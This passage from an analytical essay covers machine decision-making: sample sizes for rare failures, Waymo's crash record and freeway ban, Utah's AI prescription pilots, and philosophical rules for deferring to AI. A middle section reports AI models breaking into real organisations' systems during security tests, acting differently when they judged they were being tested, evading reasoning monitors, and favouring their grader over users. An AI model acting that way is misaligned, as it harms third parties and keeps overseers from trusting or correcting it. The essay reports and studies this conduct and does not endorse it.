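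The division also changes the person's job. A radiologist who sees only the doubtful scans has a harder day and loses touch with what normal scans look like, which is a new form of Bainbridge's problem. Somebody has to keep checking a random sample of the cases that the machine decides alone, and greater confidence requires a larger sample. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those decisions are wrong, a hospital has to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors. It has to repeat this whenever the program or the patients change.

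## Machines that act without review of each case, 2016 to 2026

The figure of 3,000 error-free decisions that a hospital would have to check comes from a general rule about rare failures. The rule matters most when a machine acts before anyone reviews the case, because nobody can stop a mistake before it takes effect. The eye-screening program IDx-DR has worked this way since 2018. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, Utah is moving towards prescriptions that no doctor checks, and general-purpose agents carry out long computer tasks on their own.

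### The rule of three

If a machine fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose it does get through all n. Any failure rate that gave this less than a 5% chance of happening is then hard to believe. The highest rate still worth taking seriously is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for large n is very nearly

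p = 3 / n

After 100 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3%, and after 10,000 it could be 0.03%. Put another way, a clean record is good evidence against a failure rate only if that rate would have produced about three failures by now. (The shortcut is rough for small samples. For MYCIN's ten meningitis cases it gives 30%, and the exact equation gives 26%.)

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, estimated how much driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no more deadly than that, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A single death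 would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are better than people takes longer still. If H is the human death rate and λ is the car's true rate, the distance required is

n = λ × (2.49 / (H − λ))²

The 2.49 corresponds to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Detecting a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or five centuries for the same fleet. Larger differences are much easier to detect, because the formula squares the gap between the rates. Differences in more common events are also easier to detect. Crashes injure about 70 times as many people as they kill, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches the human injury rate.

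Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulations and small pilot schemes, with regulations that change as evidence comes in. Their calculation assumes that the car stays the same, but each software update slightly changes how it drives, so miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

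### Waymo on city streets

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has by far the largest published record of driving without a human driver. The company counts 271.3 million such miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars were in about 182 crashes that injured someone, while average human drivers would have been in about 1,023 over the same distance in the same places.

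| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's own researchers calculated the human crash rates. They took police records of crashes in the counties where the cars operate, kept only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and divided by the miles people drove there. Because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, they raised the human injury rate to compensate. They also weighted each area by how much Waymo drove in it, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others.

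The benchmark counts the vehicles involved in crashes, which usually outnumber the crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars count toward the benchmark, but when a Waymo collides with a human driver, only one car counts toward Waymo's total. Across the United States there are 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles and only 1.9 crashes, so comparing Waymo with the second figure would make it look much worse than it is.

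Waymo's advantage doesn't seem to depend on the choices it made in calculating the human benchmark, though the company has an interest in the result. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would be 74%. The airbag figures, which aren't adjusted this way, show an advantage of 82%. Waymo has published its method in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data.

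*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a separate comparison by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The institute's researchers read the reports on 736 crashes of automated vehicles and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police, instead of adjusting the human figures. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, their crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. The institute still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash per mile.

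The human drivers in these comparisons include some who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That makes the comparison right for a city deciding whether to allow the service, since those drivers are on its roads. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison, but no public data exist for taxis. The fact that Waymo's cars are newer explains little of their advantage. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

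Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because its cars have driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would cause roughly three deaths over this distance. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark, so they likely prevent deaths too. That conclusion assumes that deaths follow the same pattern as serious injuries, and the reduction in crashes varies by type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common than for human drivers, while rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less common.

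### Closed freeway lanes

These figures exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars had driven too little for a comparison. The company began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025 and paused in May 2026. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo told the federal government in June that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times, and it later resumed service.

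On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from all its freeways on 11 November. The state's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every other market.

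Waymo then issued two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and a software update had already addressed the problem. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no remedy for that yet except to keep the cars off freeways.

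Waymo stresses that nobody was hurt. The recall documents list 11 entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which ended in a collision. But 11 entries are too few to show that driving into a closed lane is safe. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of 11 entries without one. The workers behind the barriers had also not agreed to be exposed to that risk.

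The ban is compatible with the crash figures. Those figures are averages over ordinary streets, and they don't count a car that enters a work zone and hits nothing. Waymo's cars also run much the same software, so a fault in one is likely to be present in thousands, while a person who misreads a barrier affects only one car.

In return, a single update can correct the whole fleet if it works, but each announced fix needs its own test. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal regulators are investigating whether the update failed, because most of the violations came after it.

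California allows Waymo to operate on city streets but has banned it from freeways until it shows that its cars reliably recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles. Nobody knows whether the ban will prevent injuries overall, because some passengers will make the same trips with human drivers, and there are no comparable freeway crash rates for Waymo's cars and human drivers. The stronger argument for the ban is that the fault came back after Waymo had paused the service to deal with it.

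### Prescriptions in Utah

Harm from bad prescriptions is harder to count than car crashes, because it may appear weeks later and look like part of the illness. In January 2026 Utah began allowing a chatbot called Doctronic to renew prescriptions. State law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but officials can waive laws for AI companies whose products they think are promising.

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how a program renews prescriptions. Patients confirm their identity on a website and answer questions about their drugs and medical history. The program checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and, if it finds no problem, sends the renewal to a local pharmacy. If something needs more attention, the program refers the patient to one of the company's doctors.

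The scheme began with about 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The company expects to fully automate renewals after that.

If doctors found no errors in the first 250 renewals, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. If one renewal in 1,000 would cause a dangerous drug interaction, the doctors would have a 78% chance of seeing no such case among those 250. The first phase can therefore reveal common mistakes, but finding rare ones would take many more checks after the doctors stop reviewing each renewal.

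Doctronic's early evidence was that its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This doesn't show who was right in the other four cases, or whether both were wrong in some of the cases where they agreed. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years. A more useful test would follow patients after Doctronic renewed their prescriptions, and compare their side effects and missed doses with those of patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs.

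In March, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to halt the programme because of the risk of side effects and drug interactions. The board's head, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news. The five people who oversee it are AI specialists, and none is a doctor. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that he did not oppose AI prescribing but that a program should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. It is unclear whether the program needs federal approval as a medical device, and the company's executives would not say whether they had sought it.

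The weight of these objections depends on what patients would otherwise do. Someone who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine, and a renewal within minutes prevents that. But at an appointment, a doctor may notice something the patient didn't think to mention. The program can refer only the problems it recognises, and MYCIN's cholera advice shows that an unrecognised problem can look harmless. A count of wrongly renewed drugs would leave out illnesses that nobody looked for.

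In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One, from Nolla Health, writes first prescriptions for acne. It has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A first prescription requires a diagnosis, so the program can go wrong in more ways than one that renews a doctor's prescription. Acne is seldom dangerous, but the strongest drugs for it can cause severe birth defects, so safety depends on which drugs the program may prescribe as well as on how well it diagnoses.

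*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment. Their records could be used to compare the AI with ordinary care, which a chatbot company would struggle to do alone.

### Agents that entered real systems

Waymo's software can steer, brake and accelerate, and Doctronic can renew a prescription or refer the patient. But an agent with internet access can do much of what a person can do with a computer, so nobody can list all its possible failures in advance. High scores on professional tests show that the underlying model can do a task well, but they don't measure what else the agent might do to complete it.

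In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during its security tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. In each test, a model had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released malware that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database.

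Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. On that account, they had honestly mistaken real systems for simulated ones. The company later tested this explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the record and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

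The researchers also showed the original evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that hadn't worked on the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the mistake evidently didn't come from a lack of ability. Anthropic calls the problem biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. It uses the term recklessness for the willingness to risk harm for the sake of the task.

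Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so better instructions might have prevented much of the harm in that case. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

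It is hard to say how rare such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' runs and found only these four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one in 70 million. But in a security exercise that Anthropic designed so that a model could complete it only by going outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Most of the 481 million runs presumably gave the model neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anyone. A user needs to know the failure rate in the situations the agent will meet, and the mix of situations changes whenever people give agents new work.

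Several facts limit what can be concluded from the incidents. The models pursued no goal beyond the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. They ran without the safeguards that released models normally have, and the filters on one public model would have blocked the three main attacks. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

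### Whether a model behaves in use as it does in tests

Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe. The company had never set a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one, but says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in use is an unsolved research problem.

Testing models is difficult partly because they can often distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of a million situations that it takes for tests. By the rule of three, its rate of misbehaviour in such situations is probably below 3 in a million. This result does not limit its rate in situations it takes for real, unless there is some reason to think the two rates are similar. For a program that reads mammograms, scans from ordinary clinics can settle the same question, because the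 program cannot deliberately treat test scans differently.

In the rebuilt version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The result doesn't show whether they would refrain from the same actions against a real company or excuse them by claiming that it, too, was simulated.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, faced a similar ambiguity after a separate incident. In its July 2026 test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes replays of the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful.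 Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so counting attacks can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but it has the same weakness as reading a judge's written reasons. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the sympathetic portrait that had influenced them. Anthropic tested a new program that looks for sabotage and recklessness in models' reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the program to treat the surroundings as simulated. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.

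Because of how models are trained, a model can also do well on tests without having good aims. Developers reward a model when a grader approves of its answer. If the grader approves only of helpful answers, a model that aims to please the grader behaves identically to one that aims to help its users, and no number of such tests can tell them apart.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to test whether a model aims to satisfy its grader or its users and developers. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted.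 The run included no safety training, so released models may not behave this way, but the experiment shows that this kind of training can strengthen the tendency to favour the grader and that researchers can measure it.

Besides a record of competence, users of a general-purpose agent therefore need evidence about what it is pursuing and whether it behaves in use as it does in tests, questions that didn't arise for Goldberg's formula or a mammogram program. Some of that evidence can come from experiments that set two aims against each other, reruns with altered facts, and random checks of real work. Employers trust workers who also behave better when watched, but they can draw on long experience of what motivates people, and a dishonest accountant doesn't work for thousands of firms at once, as a copied agent can.

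The evidence on current models falls well short of that standard. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong aims was low. METR reviewed the argument in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of their training or the company's safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Because METR's estimate rests mainly on the models' limited capability, the risk has to be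 assessed again for each more capable model.

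## Rules proposed for deferring to machines, 2012 to 2026

Even when tests show how often a machine is right, a person who receives its verdict still has to decide what to do with their own opinion. Philosophers studied this problem with human experts before applying it to machines. In 2012 the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski published a book defending belief on authority. She was thinking mainly of moral and religious communities, but her central rule applies to any source that judges better than the person consulting it.

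### Replacing one's own reasons

Under Zagzebski's rule, the better judge's verdict should replace one's own reasons. The review of *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the book as saying that the authority's belief in a claim p "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". A patient who accepts a specialist's diagnosis would therefore stop counting what she had read about her symptoms, whether it supported the diagnosis or contradicted it.

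The rule applies only if the patient has judged, after honest reflection, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the specialist than by working it out herself. The authority doesn't have to be a person. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, gives satellite navigation as an example, though she thinks trust between people gives human authority something a navigation system lacks.

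Her main argument for the rule is about track records and comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an investor has an adviser who picks shares better than he does. He does as well as the adviser if he always follows the advice, but worse if he follows it only when it seems right to him, because he is then relying partly on his own weaker judgement. Overriding a more accurate machine carries the same risk, even for a supervisor who can spot some of its mistakes.

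The philosopher Arnon Keren objected that the investor has to either sell or keep his shares, whereas a believer can also suspend judgement, and avoids some false beliefs by doing so when he disagrees with the expert. Zagzebski replied that the expert can also find the evidence inconclusive, and that the believer should then suspend judgement too. This reply applies to a machine only if the machine reports when it can't reach a judgement, as the eye-screening program IDx-DR does with unreadable pictures.

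Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives a different argument for replacement. An expert has normally already considered whatever a layperson knows about the subject, so a layperson who adds that knowledge to the expert's verdict counts it twice. Grundmann says the argument fails if the layperson has evidence that the expert doesn't share, if the expert is relying on reasons from outside her field, or if the same evidence reasonably supports more than one answer.

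The hardest cases for replacement are verdicts that seem absurd. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She thinks the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority because the advice is outrageous. Grundmann answers that the patient can't overrule the doctor with medical opinions she has already set aside. He compares her to someone who has learned that a red lamp is shining on some objects. However vividly red the objects look, their appearance is no evidence that the lamp is off. In his view, the patient needs a reason from outside medicine, such as the impossibility of swallowing so many pills.

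Grundmann's answer is less convincing for machines. A patient can assume that a doctor knows what everybody knows, so a doctor's strange instruction may well have a good reason. Nobody could assume that about MYCIN, which treated cholera but had no information that the patient might die of fluid loss. An absurd answer is therefore better evidence of a mistake when it comes from a program that may lack ordinary knowledge.

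### Lange's four grounds for withholding deference

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some machines are reliable enough to count as authorities in their fields. Some philosophers disagree because they think an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend a position similar to Lange's, that a machine can be a source of authority whether or not it is an expert.

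But Lange rejects replacing human judgement. A machine's success encourages users to assume that it accounts for everything they know, when it may not. Human experts often hesitate or contradict themselves when out of their depth, but a program's wrong answers can look just like its right ones. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output has no way to notice a mistake.

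On Lange's alternative, a "total evidence" view, the output is a strong reason that the user adds to her own reasons. She defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders in four situations:

1. The case lies outside the domain in which the machine has proved itself.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring error.
3. A comparably reliable person or machine disagrees.
4. The user has independent evidence that the machine plausibly did not consider.

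Earlier cases show how these rules would work. A doctor in Indiana who used the pneumonia network from New York was using it outside its proven domain. Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes were a recurring error, and California responded by withdrawing permission to drive on freeways but not on city streets. Disagreement from an equally good specialist is a reason to look again, although it doesn't show who is right. Agreement can also mislead, since two language models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. The broken leg is the standard example of evidence that a formula lacked.

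Despite its name, Lange's rule is close to replacement. If none of the four grounds applies, the user defers, and the fourth ground is nearly the same as an exception that Grundmann already allows. The practical disagreement is about how readily people should think an exception applies. Most of the bail judges who overrode a risk score presumably believed they had noticed something it left out, and 90% of them did worse than the score. The fourth ground is safest when the user can name a fact, knows that the machine didn't have it, and has some idea of how much it matters.

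Lange sees two further benefits in his rule. Experts who have to watch for exceptions will keep their skills, and the need for someone to spot exceptions is a reason for human control that doesn't depend on moral or political values. Both are predictions about how people behave, and the evidence on human oversight is mixed at best. Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard, though some programs for reading medical images come close.

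Deference may also defeat the purpose of asking. Lange (2026) argues that a psychotherapy patient who adopts a chatbot's account of her problems doesn't develop the self-knowledge and critical reflection that therapy is for. Zagzebski likewise thinks people can take moral beliefs on authority but can't get moral understanding that way. For this reason, a chatbot that is 90% accurate might be an excellent source of diagnoses but a poor therapist.

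### When 90% becomes 75%

Suppose a program reads a chest scan and gives a 90% chance that a shadow on the lung is cancer. The doctor knows that the patient recently had an infection in the same part of the lung. Suppose also that 20% of patients with cancer have had such an infection, compared with 60% of patients whose shadow has another cause. The likelihood ratio of this evidence is 20/60, or 1/3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of cancer by that ratio:

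(0.90 / 0.10) × 1/3 = 9 × 1/3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%, so a doctor who knows the program saw only the scan should lower her estimate to 75%.

If the program had also read the patient's notes and properly accounted for the infection, the answer would stay at 90%. Without the infection, the program would have given odds of 27 to 1, or about 96%. A doctor who went down to 75% would be counting the infection twice. If she thought there was an even chance that the program had counted it, her estimate should be 82.5%, halfway between 75% and 90%.

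The multiplication also assumes that, among patients with cancer and among those without it, the infection is unrelated to the program's input. If the infection changed the shape of the shadow, the 90% would already partly reflect it, even if the program was never given the notes, and the right figure would lie somewhere between 75% and 90%.

The difference matters if the surgeon operates only when the chance of cancer is above 80%. But the infection doesn't make cancer improbable. The contrary evidence would need a likelihood ratio below 1/9 to bring the probability below 50%. Unlike a vague impression, a hip cast easily meets that standard as evidence that a man won't go to the cinema.

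A doctor's own opinion can go into the same calculation. If she is right about 75% of patients with cancer and 75% of those without it, her independent verdict of "no cancer" has a likelihood ratio of 0.25/0.75, again 1/3. The program's answer is still the more probable one, but less certain. So when the machine is clearly the better judge, replacing one's own reasons with its answer usually gives the same yes-or-no result as weighing the two together. The two methods differ more often about how confident to be, and the total-evidence view, which weighs both, is right about that as long as the doctor's evidence is independent.

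### Two tests for handing over a decision

Those rules guide a person who already has a machine's answer, but a hospital or government must first decide whether to use the machine at all. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues proposed a strict test for this decision, based on decades of research showing that pilots and plant operators watch an unreliable machine closely but stop watching one that is nearly always right. The most dangerous machine is therefore one that is reliable enough to make its supervisor complacent but still makes serious mistakes.

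Zerilli and colleagues concluded that organisations should generally not use a machine for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a human. They argued that once a machine is that good, it hardly matters if its supervisor stops paying attention. They recommended splitting large decisions into parts, so that the machine handles only the parts it excels at and people can't interfere with those parts. For example, a machine might check passports at a border while officers and dogs look for drugs.

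They made an exception for plainly imperfect tools that have information or methods a person lacks, such as some risk scores. Nobody thinks such a tool is infallible, so a judge can stay alert while using it. The later bail study supports only part of this, because the judges were certainly not complacent but most of them made the results worse.

The test also treats being better than a human and being nearly perfect as the same standard. When an outcome is hard for anyone to predict, a machine can meet the first standard without meeting the second. A bail score, for example, may be far from perfect and still be much better than the judges. If the reason for the test is that the supervisor will stop catching errors, it should compare the machine's errors without a supervisor to the errors people would make without the machine, and a machine can do better in that comparison without being nearly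 perfect.

In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, Dhar (2016) plots decisions by predictability, meaning how much better than chance the best available system performs, and by how serious the consequences of each error are. A rising line, the "automation frontier", separates decisions for machines from decisions for people, so the more serious the errors, the more predictable a problem must be before a machine should decide it. Spam filtering falls on the machine's side because mistakes do little harm. Predicting diabetes fell on the human side in 2016 because a missed case can lead to the loss of a limb. Better data can move a problem across the line, and so can a new law that changes the consequences of an error.

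Dhar's map makes people consider how bad a mistake would be, which a ranking by accuracy doesn't. But its measure of predictability compares the machine with chance, not with the person who would otherwise decide. Dhar notes that people do little better than chance at long-term investing. If neither a person nor a machine can predict something, low predictability is no reason to prefer the person.

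Higher stakes strengthen the case for human judgement only if the machine's errors are of a worse kind than the person's, or if the machine's error rate is not well known. Suppose a machine is wrong in 4% of cases and a person in 8%, and each error costs $1 million. The average loss per case is $40,000 with the machine and $80,000 with the person. If each error costs ten times as much, both losses rise tenfold, and the machine's loss is still half the person's.

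Dhar answers that last point well, arguing that people can apply common sense to a bizarre situation, whereas we can't be sure what a machine has learned or how it will act in an unfamiliar case. The more harmful an error, the more a rare failure can add to the average loss, and the more cases somebody has to check before relying on the 4%. The prospect of serious harm is therefore a reason to demand more evidence about the machine, and to keep the decision with people until that evidence exists.

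### Whether the machine has to give a reason

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that if a hospital has excellent evidence that a program is accurate, doctors shouldn't be stopped from using it because no one there knows how it reaches its answers. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. They prescribed both because trials showed that the drugs helped.

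London added that plausible explanations have often led doctors to harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed that taking more tissue would stop a cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Researchers had good theoretical reasons to expect large doses of certain vitamins to prevent lung cancer, but in one trial the people who took them got more cancer and died more often. In London's view, patients are safer with a program that has passed a careful test than with one whose reasoning merely sounds right.

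Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, also argue that a reliable process can justify belief in its results even if no one can follow its steps. Their theory originally concerned computer simulations, and applying it to learned models requires agreement on what would show that those models are reliable. They accept that a trustworthy result doesn't settle what a doctor should do. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, emphasize this difference between a justified belief and a justified action. A patient may have good grounds to believe a program's 90% figure and still need to know whether the treatment it recommends reflects what she cares about.

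Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, questions whether hospitals and courts have to choose between accuracy and understanding. Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and previous convictions, simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones. One of her examples has just three rules, and it matches the accuracy of COMPAS on the Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years in any of these cases:

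- The defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The defendant has more than three previous offences.

Anyone can check this model by hand, but the company that sells COMPAS keeps its formula secret. Rudin points out that COMPAS might be perfectly understandable if the company published the formula. Keeping it secret is a business decision, whereas a deep neural network is opaque because it is complex.

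She is equally critical of programs that explain a black box after the event by using a second model to imitate it. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that both use the same facts. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in American data, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce the predictions of a model that never used it. A defendant would then hear, falsely, that the original model had flagged him for being Black.

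Rudin's strongest argument concerns evidence from outside the database. She says that COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and that judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. A judge who doesn't know this can't tell whether to adjust the score, just as the doctor in the lung example can't choose between 90% and 75% without knowing whether the program counted the infection. A list of the program's inputs would often be enough to prevent this mistake. But if the infection is on the list, people can see how much weight it received only if they can read the model.

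London and Rudin disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. London objects to giving up accuracy for explanation, and Rudin says this is usually unnecessary. She suggests a law against black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. London's argument gives no reason to oppose such a law. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how well interpretable models do on the same task, so buyers could see what the black box adds.

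The conflict arises when the simple model is less accurate. In the New York bail study, choosing an ordinary regression would have given up about a fifth of the improvement, meaning more people needlessly jailed or more court dates missed. For reading scans, Rudin thinks designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, but this has to be shown for each program. London and others have called a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that doctors may prefer a system they can understand. The Leeds team found that this matters in practice when doctors stopped consulting its program.

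General-purpose models are a problem for both sides. London would allow a machine to do only the specific tasks it has been tested on, but people use these models for tasks that nobody listed in advance. The models also write out reasons, which resembles what Rudin wants, but Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that this reasoning often differs from the computation that produced the answer. A user therefore can't rely on it to find out which factors affected the answer.

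### Responsibility, appeal and human judgement

Some objections apply even to a proven, readable machine. One is that nobody may be responsible for its mistakes. A program can't be punished or feel remorse. Its developers may not have foreseen the error, and the operator may have had no way to detect it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Keeping a person nominally in charge can make it worse, because that person may take the blame for a failure they had no real chance to prevent. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet had about a minute to question the computer's identification.

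Some parts of responsibility are easier to arrange than others. A law or contract can make a company compensate victims. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for its program's results. A European Union directive that takes effect on 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, so its producer can be liable for injuries caused by a defect even if no one proves negligence. Such rules also address Rudin's complaint that a company can profit from a risk score while the prisoner suffers from its errors. They don't provide a person who can be blamed or apologise, but a hospital can name someone to be responsible for the decision to use a program and for checking that it still works.

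A second objection is that people can't challenge a machine's decision. A meaningful appeal requires the facts the machine used, an explanation of how it used them, and someone with the power to change the result. Robodebt had an appeals system, but rulings against the scheme never corrected its rule. A machine could in principle make appeals easier, because anyone with access can rerun it with one fact changed, which is impossible with a judge. But the owner has to grant that access, and the machine's accuracy gives them no reason to.

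The deepest objection is that people are owed a human decision even if it is no better than a machine's. Weizenbaum made an early version of this argument against computer judges. In 2019 the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson gave a different argument, that in a democracy those who judge should themselves be liable to judgement. Unlike a program, a judge who sends someone to prison could one day be tried under the same law.

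Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans to choose between equally accurate AI systems for 16 kinds of task. One system couldn't explain its decisions, one explained reasoning that felt foreign, and one reasoned as a thoughtful person would. Most participants chose the humanlike system for bail decisions, allocating medical resources and military targeting, while many had no preference for weather forecasts. The survey was small, and because it held accuracy equal, it doesn't show how many extra errors people would accept to get the reasoning they prefer. Most participants also rated accuracy as essential. They were choosing only between machines, so a humanlike machine might satisfy some people who now ask for a human.

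### A right to human involvement in European law

The European Union turned some of these objections into law with its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

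The word "solely" seemed to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommended. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay, and banks use its scores. A person who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that the bank had made the decision.

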